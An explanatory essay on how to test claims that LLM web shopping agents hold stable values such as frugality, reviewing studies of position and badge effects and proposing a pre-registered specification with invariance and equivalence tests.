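# Criteria for attributing a stable value orientation to a web agent

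## What is being claimed when a web agent is said to hold a value

A web agent is a language model with tools that let it read and act on websites to complete a task for a user. The user types an instruction such as "buy headphones" or "book a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles", and the agent opens a site, searches, chooses an option and makes the purchase. Commercial examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser.

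An instruction such as "Buy headphones" doesn't specify a price, brand or quality, so the agent has to choose them. Researchers have begun to study how agents do this, and some report that agents given no preferences act on values of their own, such as frugality. That is a claim about why the agents made certain purchases, and the same purchases can have many different explanations.

### From prompt to purchase

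The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it pages and carries out its actions. A run starts with the task prompt. The scaffold then passes the model an observation of the current page, as a screenshot, a structured text version of its elements, or both. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action, such as clicking a button, typing text or scrolling down. The scaffold performs the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this loop of perceiving, planning and acting with the single question-and-answer exchanges that researchers have mostly used to study how language models make decisions.

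A much shorter loop is enough for some purposes. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had their agent open a mock shop, take one screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, explain its reasoning and put one product in the cart. Those eight products, with their prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page, are the choice set, meaning the options an agent can pick from in one trial. With a loop this short, it is easy to see that the cause of a choice could be in the wording of the prompt, the page or the model. Someone who attributes a value to the agent is claiming that the cause is in the model.

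### Choices, preferences and values

Suppose an agent buys the cheaper milk in nine runs out of ten. This is a choice pattern, a recorded frequency that doesn't explain the choices. A preference is a disposition to choose one kind of option over another in a given type of choice, including in cases nobody has tested. If the agent prefers cheaper milk, it would still have bought the cheaper carton even if it had been listed at the bottom of the page.

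Philosophers disagree about what a preference involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Another encyclopedia entry, *Preferences*, describes one view on which a preference is a possible cause of action, and a thinner view on which it is only a tendency to perform certain actions under certain conditions. The thinner view is enough for testing software because it gives a definite prediction about behaviour and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a web agent evaluates anything.

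A value orientation is a general priority, such as frugality, that would explain preferences across many types of choice. A frugal agent should lean towards cheaper milk, flights, hotels and rental cars. An agent that reliably buys budget headphones but books expensive hotels has at least two preferences, but it isn't frugal. Claiming that an agent holds a value therefore requires much more evidence than claiming that it has a preference, because the value claim predicts more of its choices.

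### A study that makes the claim

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) similarly treat values as relatively stable principles about what is desirable and preferences as context-dependent choices among available options. Their study is useful to examine because they attribute values to agents outright and describe enough of the design for a reader to check the inference.

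The researchers built replicas of six websites: Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp, Avis, Airbnb and Zillow. The 14 tasks they set on these sites covered three purchases (milk, headphones and shoes), two flights, a coffee shop to work from, a restaurant for dinner, three car rentals, two hotel bookings and two homes. Four agents attempted the tasks. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ran in an open-source scaffold called Browser-use, and the fourth agent was OpenAI's Operator. All four date from 2024 or 2025.

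In most runs, the prompt introduced a user, a 30-year-old called Sarah, who values one particular thing, and defined that thing. The researchers used six values (universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition, innovation) and six preferences (cost savings, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health, support for local businesses). In the baseline runs, the agent received only the task. After discarding runs in which the agent failed to reach the final page, the researchers had 427 traces, about 76% of the total, each containing the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the outcome. Of these, 220 came from the value prompts, 152 from the preference prompts and 55 from the baseline.

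Naming a value in the prompt changed the agents' behaviour. Agents with a universalism prompt moved towards organic products, and agents with a tradition prompt moved towards family-owned businesses. Action sequences overlapped more between runs with the same value than between runs with different values, though the overlap was small in both cases (an average similarity of 0.17 against 0.08, where 1 would mean the same mix of steps). This is evidence that agents can follow a value supplied in the prompt. Only the 55 baseline traces are relevant to whether agents have values of their own.

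Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude from those traces that web agents are "not neutral optimizers" and that, without guidance, they lean towards frugality and conformity. The numerical evidence is the price of what the agents bought in the three shopping tasks, expressed as a percentile of the prices on offer, so a low percentile means a cheap item.

| Item bought | Mean price percentile | Share of picks below the 25th percentile | Share of picks below the 40th percentile |
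|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 27.7 | not reported | 100% |
| Shoes | 41.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Headphones | 9.4 | 100% | 100% |

The headphone result looks strong and the milk result fair. The shoe result is weaker than its average suggests. Agents paid $44.26 on average, against a mean of $50.09 for all the suitable shoes on the page, but half of their picks came from the cheapest quarter of the range. The mean price percentile was 41.8, so the other half must have averaged above the 58th percentile, which is more expensive than the middle of the range.

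The researchers do not report how many times they ran each combination of task and agent, so it is unclear how many purchases each row is based on. Fourteen tasks and four agents make 56 combinations, and there are 55 baseline traces. That is about one trace per combination, which would mean roughly four purchases per product. Since about a quarter of all runs in the study failed, some combinations may have two valid traces and others none. The researchers also report no price percentiles for the flights, hotels, cars and homes, so the numbers cover only one of several types of choice.

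The other evidence is what the agents wrote. In the baseline logs, they justified purchases with phrases such as "this seems affordable" and "discount available", and when price cues were missing or ambiguous, they relied on star ratings and bestseller labels. These remarks are the only evidence for conformity, as there is no table for it comparable to the price table.

An agent's written reasons are weak evidence of why it made a choice. A log that contains the word "affordable" does not establish that price decided the choice. In the study, an agent with a tradition prompt said it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Other agents mentioned the environment but bought the item with the bigger discount. The researchers call this a reasoning-action gap. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) found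 a similar gap using dilemmas posed in text. The order in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked values when asked had a slightly negative correlation with the order inferred from their choices (−0.12 and −0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). That result is only a caution here, because a general ranking of values is different from a reason attached to one purchase.

The labels are also a problem. The study defines frugality as disciplined restraint in acquiring goods and the resourceful use of what one already has, a definition from consumer research. It lists cost savings separately as a preference, defined as a measurable reduction in spending. An agent given the task "buy headphones" cannot show restraint in acquiring goods. It can only spend less, which is cost savings by the study's definitions. Conformity has the same problem. The study defines it in terms of adherence to social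 norms, but a shopper who reads star ratings may only want headphones that work.

### Other accounts of the same purchases

A rival explanation is an account of the same choices that needs no value. At least five fit the baseline results.

The simplest alternative explanation is position. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that the option agents chose by default, without value guidance, was usually the first on the screen. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, had re-ranked the listings and was instructed to weigh price, value and signs of quality along with the match to the query. If it tended to put cheap items near the top, an agent that always clicked the first result would look frugal in the price table. The size of this effect is unknown because the researchers don't report how price and rank were related on their pages. However, there is good evidence that agents respond to position.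 Allouah and colleagues shuffled products at random and found that all three models they tested favoured the top row when price, rating and everything else were equal.

Promotional badges are labels on a listing such as "discount", "best seller" or "sponsored". The replica sites carried discount, bestseller and popularity badges in six of the 14 tasks, always on the same items, so the effect of the badge in those tasks cannot be separated from the effect of the product. One result suggests that the badge matters a great deal. When the prompt asked for frugality, agents buying headphones consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and described it as the frugal option, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less. If agents put the badge ahead of the price even when asked to be frugal, they may well do the same in the baseline, where "discount available" was one of the reasons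 they gave.

Badges also went with shorter runs. GPT-4o, with value prompts, took 2.6 steps on average in tasks with badges and 5.9 in tasks without. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap held up in a regression that controlled for task type, and it fits an agent that stops at the first item it can justify. Newer models are not immune to cues of this sort. Halimeh and colleagues ran 21,600 simulated grocery choices on six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found that both preselected defaults and social-influence cues shifted what the agents bought. Greater reasoning effort weakened the pull of the defaults and strengthened that of the social cues. If following the crowd is a value of the agent's, its strength varies with a setting that the operator can change. (Whether a badge ought to count as irrelevant is a separate matter, since a discount label can carry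 real information about price.)

The mix of items on the page alone can produce a low percentile. The milk listings included a gallon of ordinary whole milk at $4.89 and a turmeric-based milk powder at $48.99. Even a shopper with no interest in saving money would buy the gallon if asked to buy milk. An agent that buys the ordinary version of a product will look thrifty wherever that version is cheap and the expensive versions are specialities.

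Chance is another possible explanation. If agents made four purchases per product, choosing randomly and independently, all four would be among the cheapest 40% of the milk about 2.6% of the time (0.4 to the fourth power) and among the cheapest quarter of the headphones about 0.4% of the time. For shoes, two or more of the four would be among the cheapest 40% about half the time, so that result is unsurprising. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the headphone purchases if they were independent, but they may not have been. The replica sites stored each ranking and reused it for the same query, and the badges never moved, so one feature of one page could have led all four agents to choose the same pair, in which case the four purchases would provide little more information than one.

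A single run is also unreliable evidence about an individual agent. When Allouah and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4 eight fitness watches in shuffled positions, it chose the same Fitbit in 45% of trials. The agent favoured that watch, but most single runs would have ended with a different one.

The last rival explanation is that the agent is guessing what a typical user wants. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that agents never observe a user's preferences directly but infer them from the prompt, the history and whatever else is available. Language models also tend to reproduce the average pattern in their training data. Some experiments require this guess. For example, the standard prompt that Allouah and colleagues used tells the agent to choose what would suit "a typical person". An agent that buys cheap milk for this reason is predicting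 that most people don't want to overpay for milk. This explanation is harder to rule out than position or badges, because a guess about the typical user could lead the agent to the cheaper item on every page and in every order.

The agents may still have a frugal orientation, and price may have driven every one of those purchases. But Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not vary position, badges and prices independently, so their baseline data cannot be used to distinguish these explanations. The MIT Media Lab has also run more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents using ABxLab, a tool that alters shopping sites before an agent loads them. Its page for the tool reports that order, rating and nudges strongly affected the agents' choices, as did price.

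### What the claim would have to predict

To say that a web agent has a stable value orientation is to predict how it will behave in experiments that change the page, the options and the run one at a time. Four conditions cover these predictions.

Invariance requires that the agent's choice probabilities stay the same, within a preset margin, when an irrelevant feature changes. An irrelevant feature is a property of the presentation that should not alter the choice if the claimed value drives it. Sensitivity requires that the probabilities move in the predicted direction when a relevant attribute changes. A relevant attribute is a property the value is about, such as total price for frugality. Consistency requires that one ranking of the options explain the agent's choices across different choice sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats consistency as a restriction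 to test, not as a consequence of how a model works. Replication requires that the same results recur in repeated runs, on fresh pages, in other kinds of task and in later versions of the model.

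## Deciding which changes ought to alter the choice and which ought not

A tester has to decide which features of a page ought to matter before checking for invariance or sensitivity. Suppose an agent buys the headphones with a best-seller badge, and switches to another pair when the badge moves to that pair. The switch looks like a failure if the claim is that the agent is frugal, because the badge doesn't change what the user pays, but it is what the tester should expect if the claim is that the agent is conformist.

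Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the value in question, so the tester has to sort the features separately for each claim. This has to happen before the tester sees any choices, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason to treat the badge as good evidence if the tester likes the claim, or as a distraction if not.

### Options and frames

Psychologists and economists faced this problem long before web agents existed. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines invariance as the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. In one of its examples, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among those who read how many patients out of 100 survived each treatment, 18% favoured radiation. Among those who read how many died, 44% did. The effect was no smaller among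 experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

Those two descriptions are logically equivalent, so the wording clearly ought not to matter. Few changes to a web page are so clearly equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman's criterion is whether the decision maker would, on reflection, regard the two descriptions as the same problem. Researchers can ask people this. They can also ask an agent, but its answer is no better evidence than the reasons it writes down while shopping, so the tester has to use the definition of the claimed value to decide which changes ought to matter.

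Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice problem as a pair, (*A*, *f*). *A* is the set of available options, which is all that a choice depends on in the standard economic model. The frame, *f*, is observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list, the option a retailer has preselected, or the number of advertisements for each product. Web agents don't always choose the same thing twice, so the quantity to measure is the probability of choosing option *x*, P(*x* | *A*, *f*). A test of invariance changes *f* and keeps *A* fixed, while a test of sensitivity changes the options in *A* and keeps *f* fixed.

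Ignoring the frame can make an agent look more frugal than it is. One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples is a chooser who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. Suppose a shopping agent buys the first headphones under $50 on a page that lists pairs at $20, $35, $45 and $90 in shuffled order. It will pay about $33 on average, against a page average of $47.50, and never buy the $90 pair. But position alone decides which of the other three it buys. Salant and Rubinstein rank one option above another only if it is chosen over the other in every frame. By that standard, this agent prefers each of the cheap pairs to the $90 pair and has no preference among the cheap ones.

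They also caution that some information outside the list of options is relevant and shouldn't count as a frame. In their example, a matchmaker's assessment of a man rightly depends on which woman he will meet. Similarly, telling a web agent that the user is travelling with a small child changes which hotel is suitable, even though this information is not a property of any hotel.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a practical way to separate the two kinds of change. They use the term "ancillary conditions" for features of the choice environment that may affect behaviour but that an outside evaluator doesn't treat as relevant. To identify them, they imagine handing the decision to someone else. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so it is a feature of the car. The moment at which a person chooses is an ancillary condition, because its meaning changes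 when another person takes over.

This idea is easy to apply to shopping agents, because the user has already handed over the decision. The amount charged, the battery life and the delivery date all affect the user, but the row where the headphones were listed and the colour of the button don't. Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing* (2018) similarly treats frames as inputs that don't affect the payoff and that buyers encounter only at the point of sale.

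This settles which features belong to the product, but not what a shopper can learn from the rest of the page. A best-seller badge isn't part of what the user receives either, but it may be a fair guide to the quality of the headphones. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may differ on which changes ought to alter the choice. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík complains more broadly that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same across choice sets, and rely on intuition and modelling skill instead.

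### Too many distinctions, or too few

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known example. A dinner guest who can take either the last apple in the basket or nothing takes nothing. If the basket holds two apples, she takes one. Adding an apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which violates standard consistency conditions, but she is only following a rule of good manners.

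In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would rather stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option provides information about the host. Similarly, if a tester adds a "genuine" designer watch for $9 to a page of electronics, an agent may reasonably conclude that the site carries counterfeits and switch from a cheap unknown charger to a familiar brand.

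Sen's objection is a reason to test specific claims, such as "this agent is frugal", which name an aim that choices can conflict with. If the claim is only that the agent has coherent values, a defender can explain away almost any reversal by proposing a new aim. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A person might book a cheap seat for herself and a better one for her mother. Web agents normally buy for somebody else, so the tester should decide who that is and keep it the same throughout.

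There are at least two ways to accommodate Sen's examples. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that the inconsistencies disappear when the description of each option includes every feature the chooser's rule depends on. Taking the last apple is then a different option from taking an apple and leaving another. Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and list the ones a norm rules out in each choice set. They then ask whether a preference relation explains the choices among the remaining options.

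Both solutions give the analyst a lot of freedom. Under Bossert and Suzumura's definition, a tester who wrote the list after seeing the results could rule out every option the agent hadn't chosen, and any choices would then pass. Bossert and Suzumura stress that they aren't recommending arbitrary norms, but their formal method allows such norms.

Redescribing the options has the same weakness. Take an agent that picks $30 headphones over a $45 pair, the $45 pair over a $60 pair, and the $60 pair over the $30 pair. No ranking fits these choices, because they violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But if "the $30 pair when the alternative costs $45" and "the $30 pair when the alternative costs $60" count as different options, and the other two pairs are divided in the same way, each option appears in only one choice and the conflict disappears.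 As Mamou explains in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, the philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that without some further constraint on rational preferences, even transitivity becomes an empty requirement. Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

Mamou replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures what is relevant to the agent. That may be a fair defence of decision theory, but it doesn't help someone testing a web agent, because what is relevant to the agent is in dispute. The tester has to use the claimed value to decide which differences are relevant. If the claimed value is frugality, two offers count as different when the user would spend different amounts, and the tester can't later count them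 as different because one had a nicer photograph.

The opposite mistake is to accept too few differences as good reasons for a changed choice, and so to score sensible inference as bias. Frugal people don't want headphones that break within a month. If a shop sorts its listings by quality and the brands are unfamiliar, it is sensible to choose a reasonably cheap pair near the top. A tester who treated every response to rank, ratings or badges as a failure would also fail a careful human buyer.

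### A rule for sorting features

An evaluator can sort features one at a time, holding the rest of the page fixed. A feature is relevant if changing it changes how well an option serves the claimed value. It is irrelevant if changing it affects neither what the user gets nor what a careful shopper could infer about that. It is contested if changing it leaves the product and the price the same but could reasonably change what a shopper believes about them.

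Some real differences between products, such as colour in a test of frugality, have nothing to do with the claimed value. The tester should keep these equal across the options or assign them at random.

When people disagree about whether a feature should affect the agent's choice, the agent's response to it shouldn't count for or against a stable value orientation until the tester has controlled for the information the feature carries. The tester can break the link between the feature and the product and tell the agent so, or state directly whatever the feature would otherwise be evidence of. After either control, the agent ought to ignore the feature.

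### Five hard cases

Shops often list their best or most popular products first, so an agent that takes the top result may be guessing sensibly about quality. Shuffling the products, as Allouah and colleagues did in their mock shop, breaks the link between position and quality. An agent that doesn't know about the shuffling may still assume the link exists, so the tester has to state in the prompt or above the listings that the order is random. Suppose moving a product from the top to the bottom lowers its share of purchases by 20 percentage points without this notice and by 4 points with it. Most of the effect then probably came from the agent inferring quality from position. The notice may also have made the agent read the page more carefully, which the tester can check with a separate group of runs that include an equally long notice about something unrelated, such as the site's cookie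 policy.

A best-seller badge is evidence that many people bought the product, and indirectly that it works. In a test of frugality, the tester can place badges at random and explain on the page that the site is trying out badge designs. This would ruin a test of conformity, because popularity is the attribute being tested. There the badge must be truthful, and the tester should remove only what it implies about quality, for example by showing that every product got the same sound-quality score in the same laboratory test. An agent that still chooses the best seller is following the crowd for some reason other than sound quality.

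The sponsored label is harder to interpret because it could reasonably make a shopper either more or less likely to buy. A seller who pays for promotion may be confident in the product, or may be unable to sell it otherwise. Sponsored listings also tend to appear near the top, so the tester has to vary the label and the position independently. The tester can make the label uninformative by stating on the page that all the sellers paid the same fee and that the site assigned the label by lot. The label should then have no effect on a frugal agent's choice.

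Low price is the relevant attribute for frugality, so no control should remove it. But a very low price may also suggest poor quality or a fake, and an agent that avoids the cheapest pair for that reason could still be frugal. To separate price from quality, the test should offer the same model from two authorised dealers with equal ratings, delivery times and return policies, at different prices within the normal range. The page should also show the full cost. A pair at $40 plus $12 for shipping costs more than the same pair at $48 delivered, but an agent that never opens the checkout page won't see the shipping charge. Tversky and Kahneman found that presentation strongly affected choices between lotteries. All 88 respondents chose the better lottery when the format made it obvious that it was at least as good in every outcome, but 58% of 124 respondents chose the worse one when an equivalent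 format hid this.

The struck-through former price is the case most likely to mislead a tester, because responding to it looks like thrift. Headphones marked down from $80 to $50 cost the user the same as headphones that were always $50. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a related effect, in which people find it easier to forgo a discount than to accept a surcharge of the same size, and report that the credit card lobby insisted on the word "discount" for that reason. The former price might be informative, since headphones that normally sell for $80 may be better than those that normally sell for $50. A tester can rule this out by offering the same model twice. If one dealer asks $45 and another asks $50, marked down from $80, an agent that takes the second offer is spending more of the user's money in response to an apparent bargain.

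The tester should also check what the agent receives. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, remark that a chooser's perception of an object need not be objective, so one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red thing. With web agents, the difference can come from the scaffold. A screenshot shows the line through the old price, but a text version of the page may contain only "$80 $50". If the agent misreads this text, its error is not evidence about its values.

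### A written specification for "this agent is frugal"

An agent told to buy headphones has to buy a pair, but it can turn down extras. The specification below therefore defines frugality as putting low total spending ahead of optional extras when the user has stated no preference.

Under this definition, the identical offers from two dealers can't establish frugality, because almost any competent shopper, frugal or extravagant, would take the cheaper one. Those trials can show that badges or discounts sway the agent, but testing for frugality requires trials in which saving money means giving something up. In the specification, the agent chooses between a plain pair of headphones at $40 and a pair with ten more hours of battery life at $50, with everything else equal. It makes equivalent choices for flights, hotels and rental cars.

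| Entry | What the tester writes before the first run |
|---|---|
| Scope | Headphones, flights, hotels and rental cars, bought for an adult user who has stated no preference and no budget |
| Relevant attribute | Total price, including shipping, taxes and compulsory fees |
| Held equal | Seller rating, delivery time, return policy, and every product attribute except the one optional extra |
| Irrelevant features | Position, with a notice that the order is random; button colour; page background |
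| Contested features | Best-seller badge, sponsored label, former price, and unusually low prices; each counts only in runs with its control |
| Predicted direction | The agent chooses the plain option in at least 70% of trials when it costs 20% less, and more often as the saving grows |
| Tolerated margin | The plain option's share moves by no more than 5 percentage points when an irrelevant feature changes |
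| Refuting result | A share clearly below 70%, no increase as the saving grows, or a change clearly larger than 5 points |

The 70% and the 5 points are judgements. Somebody who thinks a frugal shopper would give up ten hours of battery life nearly every time should set the first figure higher. Whatever the figures, the tester should write them down, with a reason for each, before the runs begin. "Clearly" also needs a definition, and is commonly taken to mean that the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) lies on the wrong side of the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided and the tester needs more runs. A small experiment that finds no significant position effect hasn't shown that the effect is under 5 points.

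Suppose that, in runs with the notice about random order, the agent buys the plain headphones 88% of the time when they are at the top of the page and 74% when they are at the bottom, with enough runs to make the difference clear. Both figures are above 70%, so the agent leans towards saving money. But the 14-point gap refutes the claim as written, because position affects the choice more than the tester agreed to tolerate. If the gap appeared only in runs without the notice, it wouldn't count against frugality, since the agent might have taken the order as a sign of quality.

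Some unlisted features will turn out to matter. For example, an agent might favour products with longer descriptions. The tester can add description length to the specification and decide which group it belongs to, but the new entry applies only to later runs, because the tester can't use the runs that suggested the idea to test it.

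## Testing whether irrelevant changes leave the choice alone

The specification for frugality allows the plain headphones' share of purchases to shift by at most 5 percentage points when an irrelevant feature changes. To check this, the tester copies a choice set, changes one irrelevant feature in the copy, runs the agent many times on both versions, and compares how often it buys the plain pair. If the versions differ in nothing else, any gap beyond chance was caused by that feature.

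### Changing one feature and nothing else

Changing only one thing takes care, because moving the plain headphones from the bottom row to the top pushes another product down. The tester can swap just two products, or shuffle the whole page many times and compare runs with the plain headphones at the top to runs with them at the bottom. Shuffling is better for a crowded page because the result doesn't depend on one arrangement of the other products.

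The tester should alternate between the two versions, in case the provider updates the model halfway through. The tester should also count failed runs. If the agent often gives up when the plain pair is far down the page, discarding those runs may hide the effect of position.

Option labels are easy to overlook. Agents that work from screenshots usually see labels, often numbers, that the scaffold has drawn over clickable items. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models prefer particular option labels in multiple-choice questions and favour the first answer when they judge pairs. If the scaffold numbers products from the top of the page, label and position always change together. To separate their effects, the tester has to renumber the products without moving them.

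A test that varies the wording of the task should use two requests that a user would regard as the same, such as "buy headphones" and "please order a pair of headphones". "Find a good pair of headphones" is a different request, because the user is also asking for quality. Allouah and colleagues asked for "a good" product in their standard prompt, so replacing it with "buy a stapler" would change more than the wording.

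A test can change the colour or the card size (the card is the box holding a product's picture and details) for one product or for all of them. A single orange card on a white page stands out, but an orange background behind every product favours none of them. These are separate tests, since an agent could pass one and fail the other.

The last comparison, between a screenshot and structured text, is fair only if both versions contain the same information. A shopper might reasonably use photographs, so if the text listing lacks them, the tester should remove them from the screenshot or describe them in the text.

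### Why averaging over positions is not enough

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position. With two options, the tester runs half the trials in each order. With eight, eight arrangements are enough if each one shifts every option one place from the one before, with the last option moving to the front. Random shuffling gives roughly the same balance over many trials.

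Counterbalancing stops position from favouring one product in the final figures, but it doesn't make the agent's choices independent of position. If an agent always buys whichever of two products comes first, the cheaper one gets 50% of the purchases under counterbalancing. That average is correct, but it makes the agent look indifferent between the products when position decides every purchase.

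Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the deadline by which the money was needed, the size of the later reward, the order of the options, their labels and the surrounding story. The table shows how often four of the models chose the later reward when the prompt gave no deadline.

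| Model | Later reward listed second | Later reward listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose whichever option came second, although their averages alone suggest a mild preference for waiting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this pattern pure order bias, which is slightly too strong, since a model choosing purely by position would pick the later reward 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. Both models also lean slightly towards the later reward, but order has a much larger effect.

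The paper also reports order stability, the percentage of prompt pairs that got the same answer in both orders. This distinguishes an agent that chooses at random from one that always picks the first option, even though both average 50%. A random agent gives the same answer in about half the pairs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the later reward 50% of the time when the deadline was two years, but gave the same answer in none of the pairs because it was picking the first option listed. Changing the labels from a/b to x/y made almost no difference to this model, so an agent can pass a label test and still fail an order test.

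Across eight wordings of the surrounding story, some models' answers shifted by more than 20 points, while others' barely moved. However, one version emphasised long-term thinking, and a model that becomes more patient after reading it is arguably following the prompt.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, applies the same caution to prices. The agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other signals were weak. Counterbalancing the order removed this bias from the pooled estimates of what each sales cue was worth, but the paper describes those estimates as summaries across balanced orders, not as measures of a cue's strength independent of position. For example, a badge might be worth a 2% higher price when the product is listed second and 20% when it is listed first. The pooled figure would match neither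 case, so a tester should report the results for each position as well as the average.

### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose a tester runs each version 100 times, and the agent buys the plain headphones 80 times when they are in the top row and 74 times when they are in the bottom row. For two shares *p* and *q*, each from *n* independent runs, the standard error of the difference is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]. Here the standard error is about 6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −6 to 18 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 15 points, so the true effect could be far outside the margin.

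An equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary significance test starts by assuming no effect. The tester rejects the starting assumption only if the data rule it out. With a margin of 5 points, the agent passes if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The usual version, two one-sided tests, uses a 90% interval. The 95% interval below is slightly stricter and matches the rule for refuting the claim in the specification.

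| Runs per version | Bought plain pair, top row | Bought plain pair, bottom row | 95% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 74% | −6 to 18 | No | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 80% | 78% | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 80% | 77% | 1.9 to 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 88% | 74% | 11.6 to 16.4 | Yes | No |

As the 10,000-run example shows, a statistically significant effect can still be small enough to tolerate. With enough runs, a test will detect some effect of position on almost any real page, so the margin is needed to set the largest acceptable effect.

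Equivalence tests need many runs. If the agent buys the plain pair 80% of the time and position has no effect, the tester needs about 1,350 runs per version to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. By this standard, even the result for Claude Opus 4.7's answers about the delayed reward is inconclusive. The design used 48 prompt pairs without a deadline, and with so few pairs, a measured gap of 4 points could come from a true gap of zero or 10 points.

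An agent may also stay within a margin set in percentage points simply because the choice is easy. If it buys the plain pair 98% of the time, an irrelevant change may barely affect that rate. The tester should include pages on which the agent divides its purchases more evenly, since position tends to matter most in close choices.

### The ACES experiment

Allouah and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of how position and badges affect shopping agents, using their mock shop, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). They took eight Amazon products in each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, and generated 500 randomised pages per category. On each page, they shuffled the products within the two-by-four grid and put "Sponsored" tags on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a scarcity tag (such as "Only 3 Remaining") on another. They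 also randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Each model was given 4,000 pages and made a usable choice on nearly all of them.

Because everything varied at once, comparing two simple percentages would have wasted most of the data. The researchers instead fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice among several options. It gives each product *j* a score:

*V*(*j*) = position effects + badge effects + *b* × ln(price) + *c* × rating + *d* × ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

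The probability of choosing the product is its share of the exponentiated scores:

P(*j*) = exp *V*(*j*) / [exp *V*(1) + … + exp *V*(8)]

Each coefficient is a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities. A coefficient of 1.224 for the top row means moving a product there multiplies its odds against an unmoved rival by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. The product constants account for whatever makes one stapler generally more popular than another.

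| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 (against column 4) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 (against column 4) | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 (against column 4) | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Sponsored tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
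| Scarcity tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |

If all eight products were identical, an invariant agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. On these coefficients, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the second place in the top row about 27%. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner about 37% of the time. The effect of column differed between models, so a tester can't correct for position with one standard adjustment.

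The badge effects were also large. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the Overall Pick tag raised that to 24.3% for Claude, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini. A sponsored tag lowered it to about 8% or 9%. Since the researchers assigned the tags at random, differences in product quality can't explain these effects. But badges are a contested feature, and the agents didn't know that the tags were random, so these results aren't evidence against frugality.

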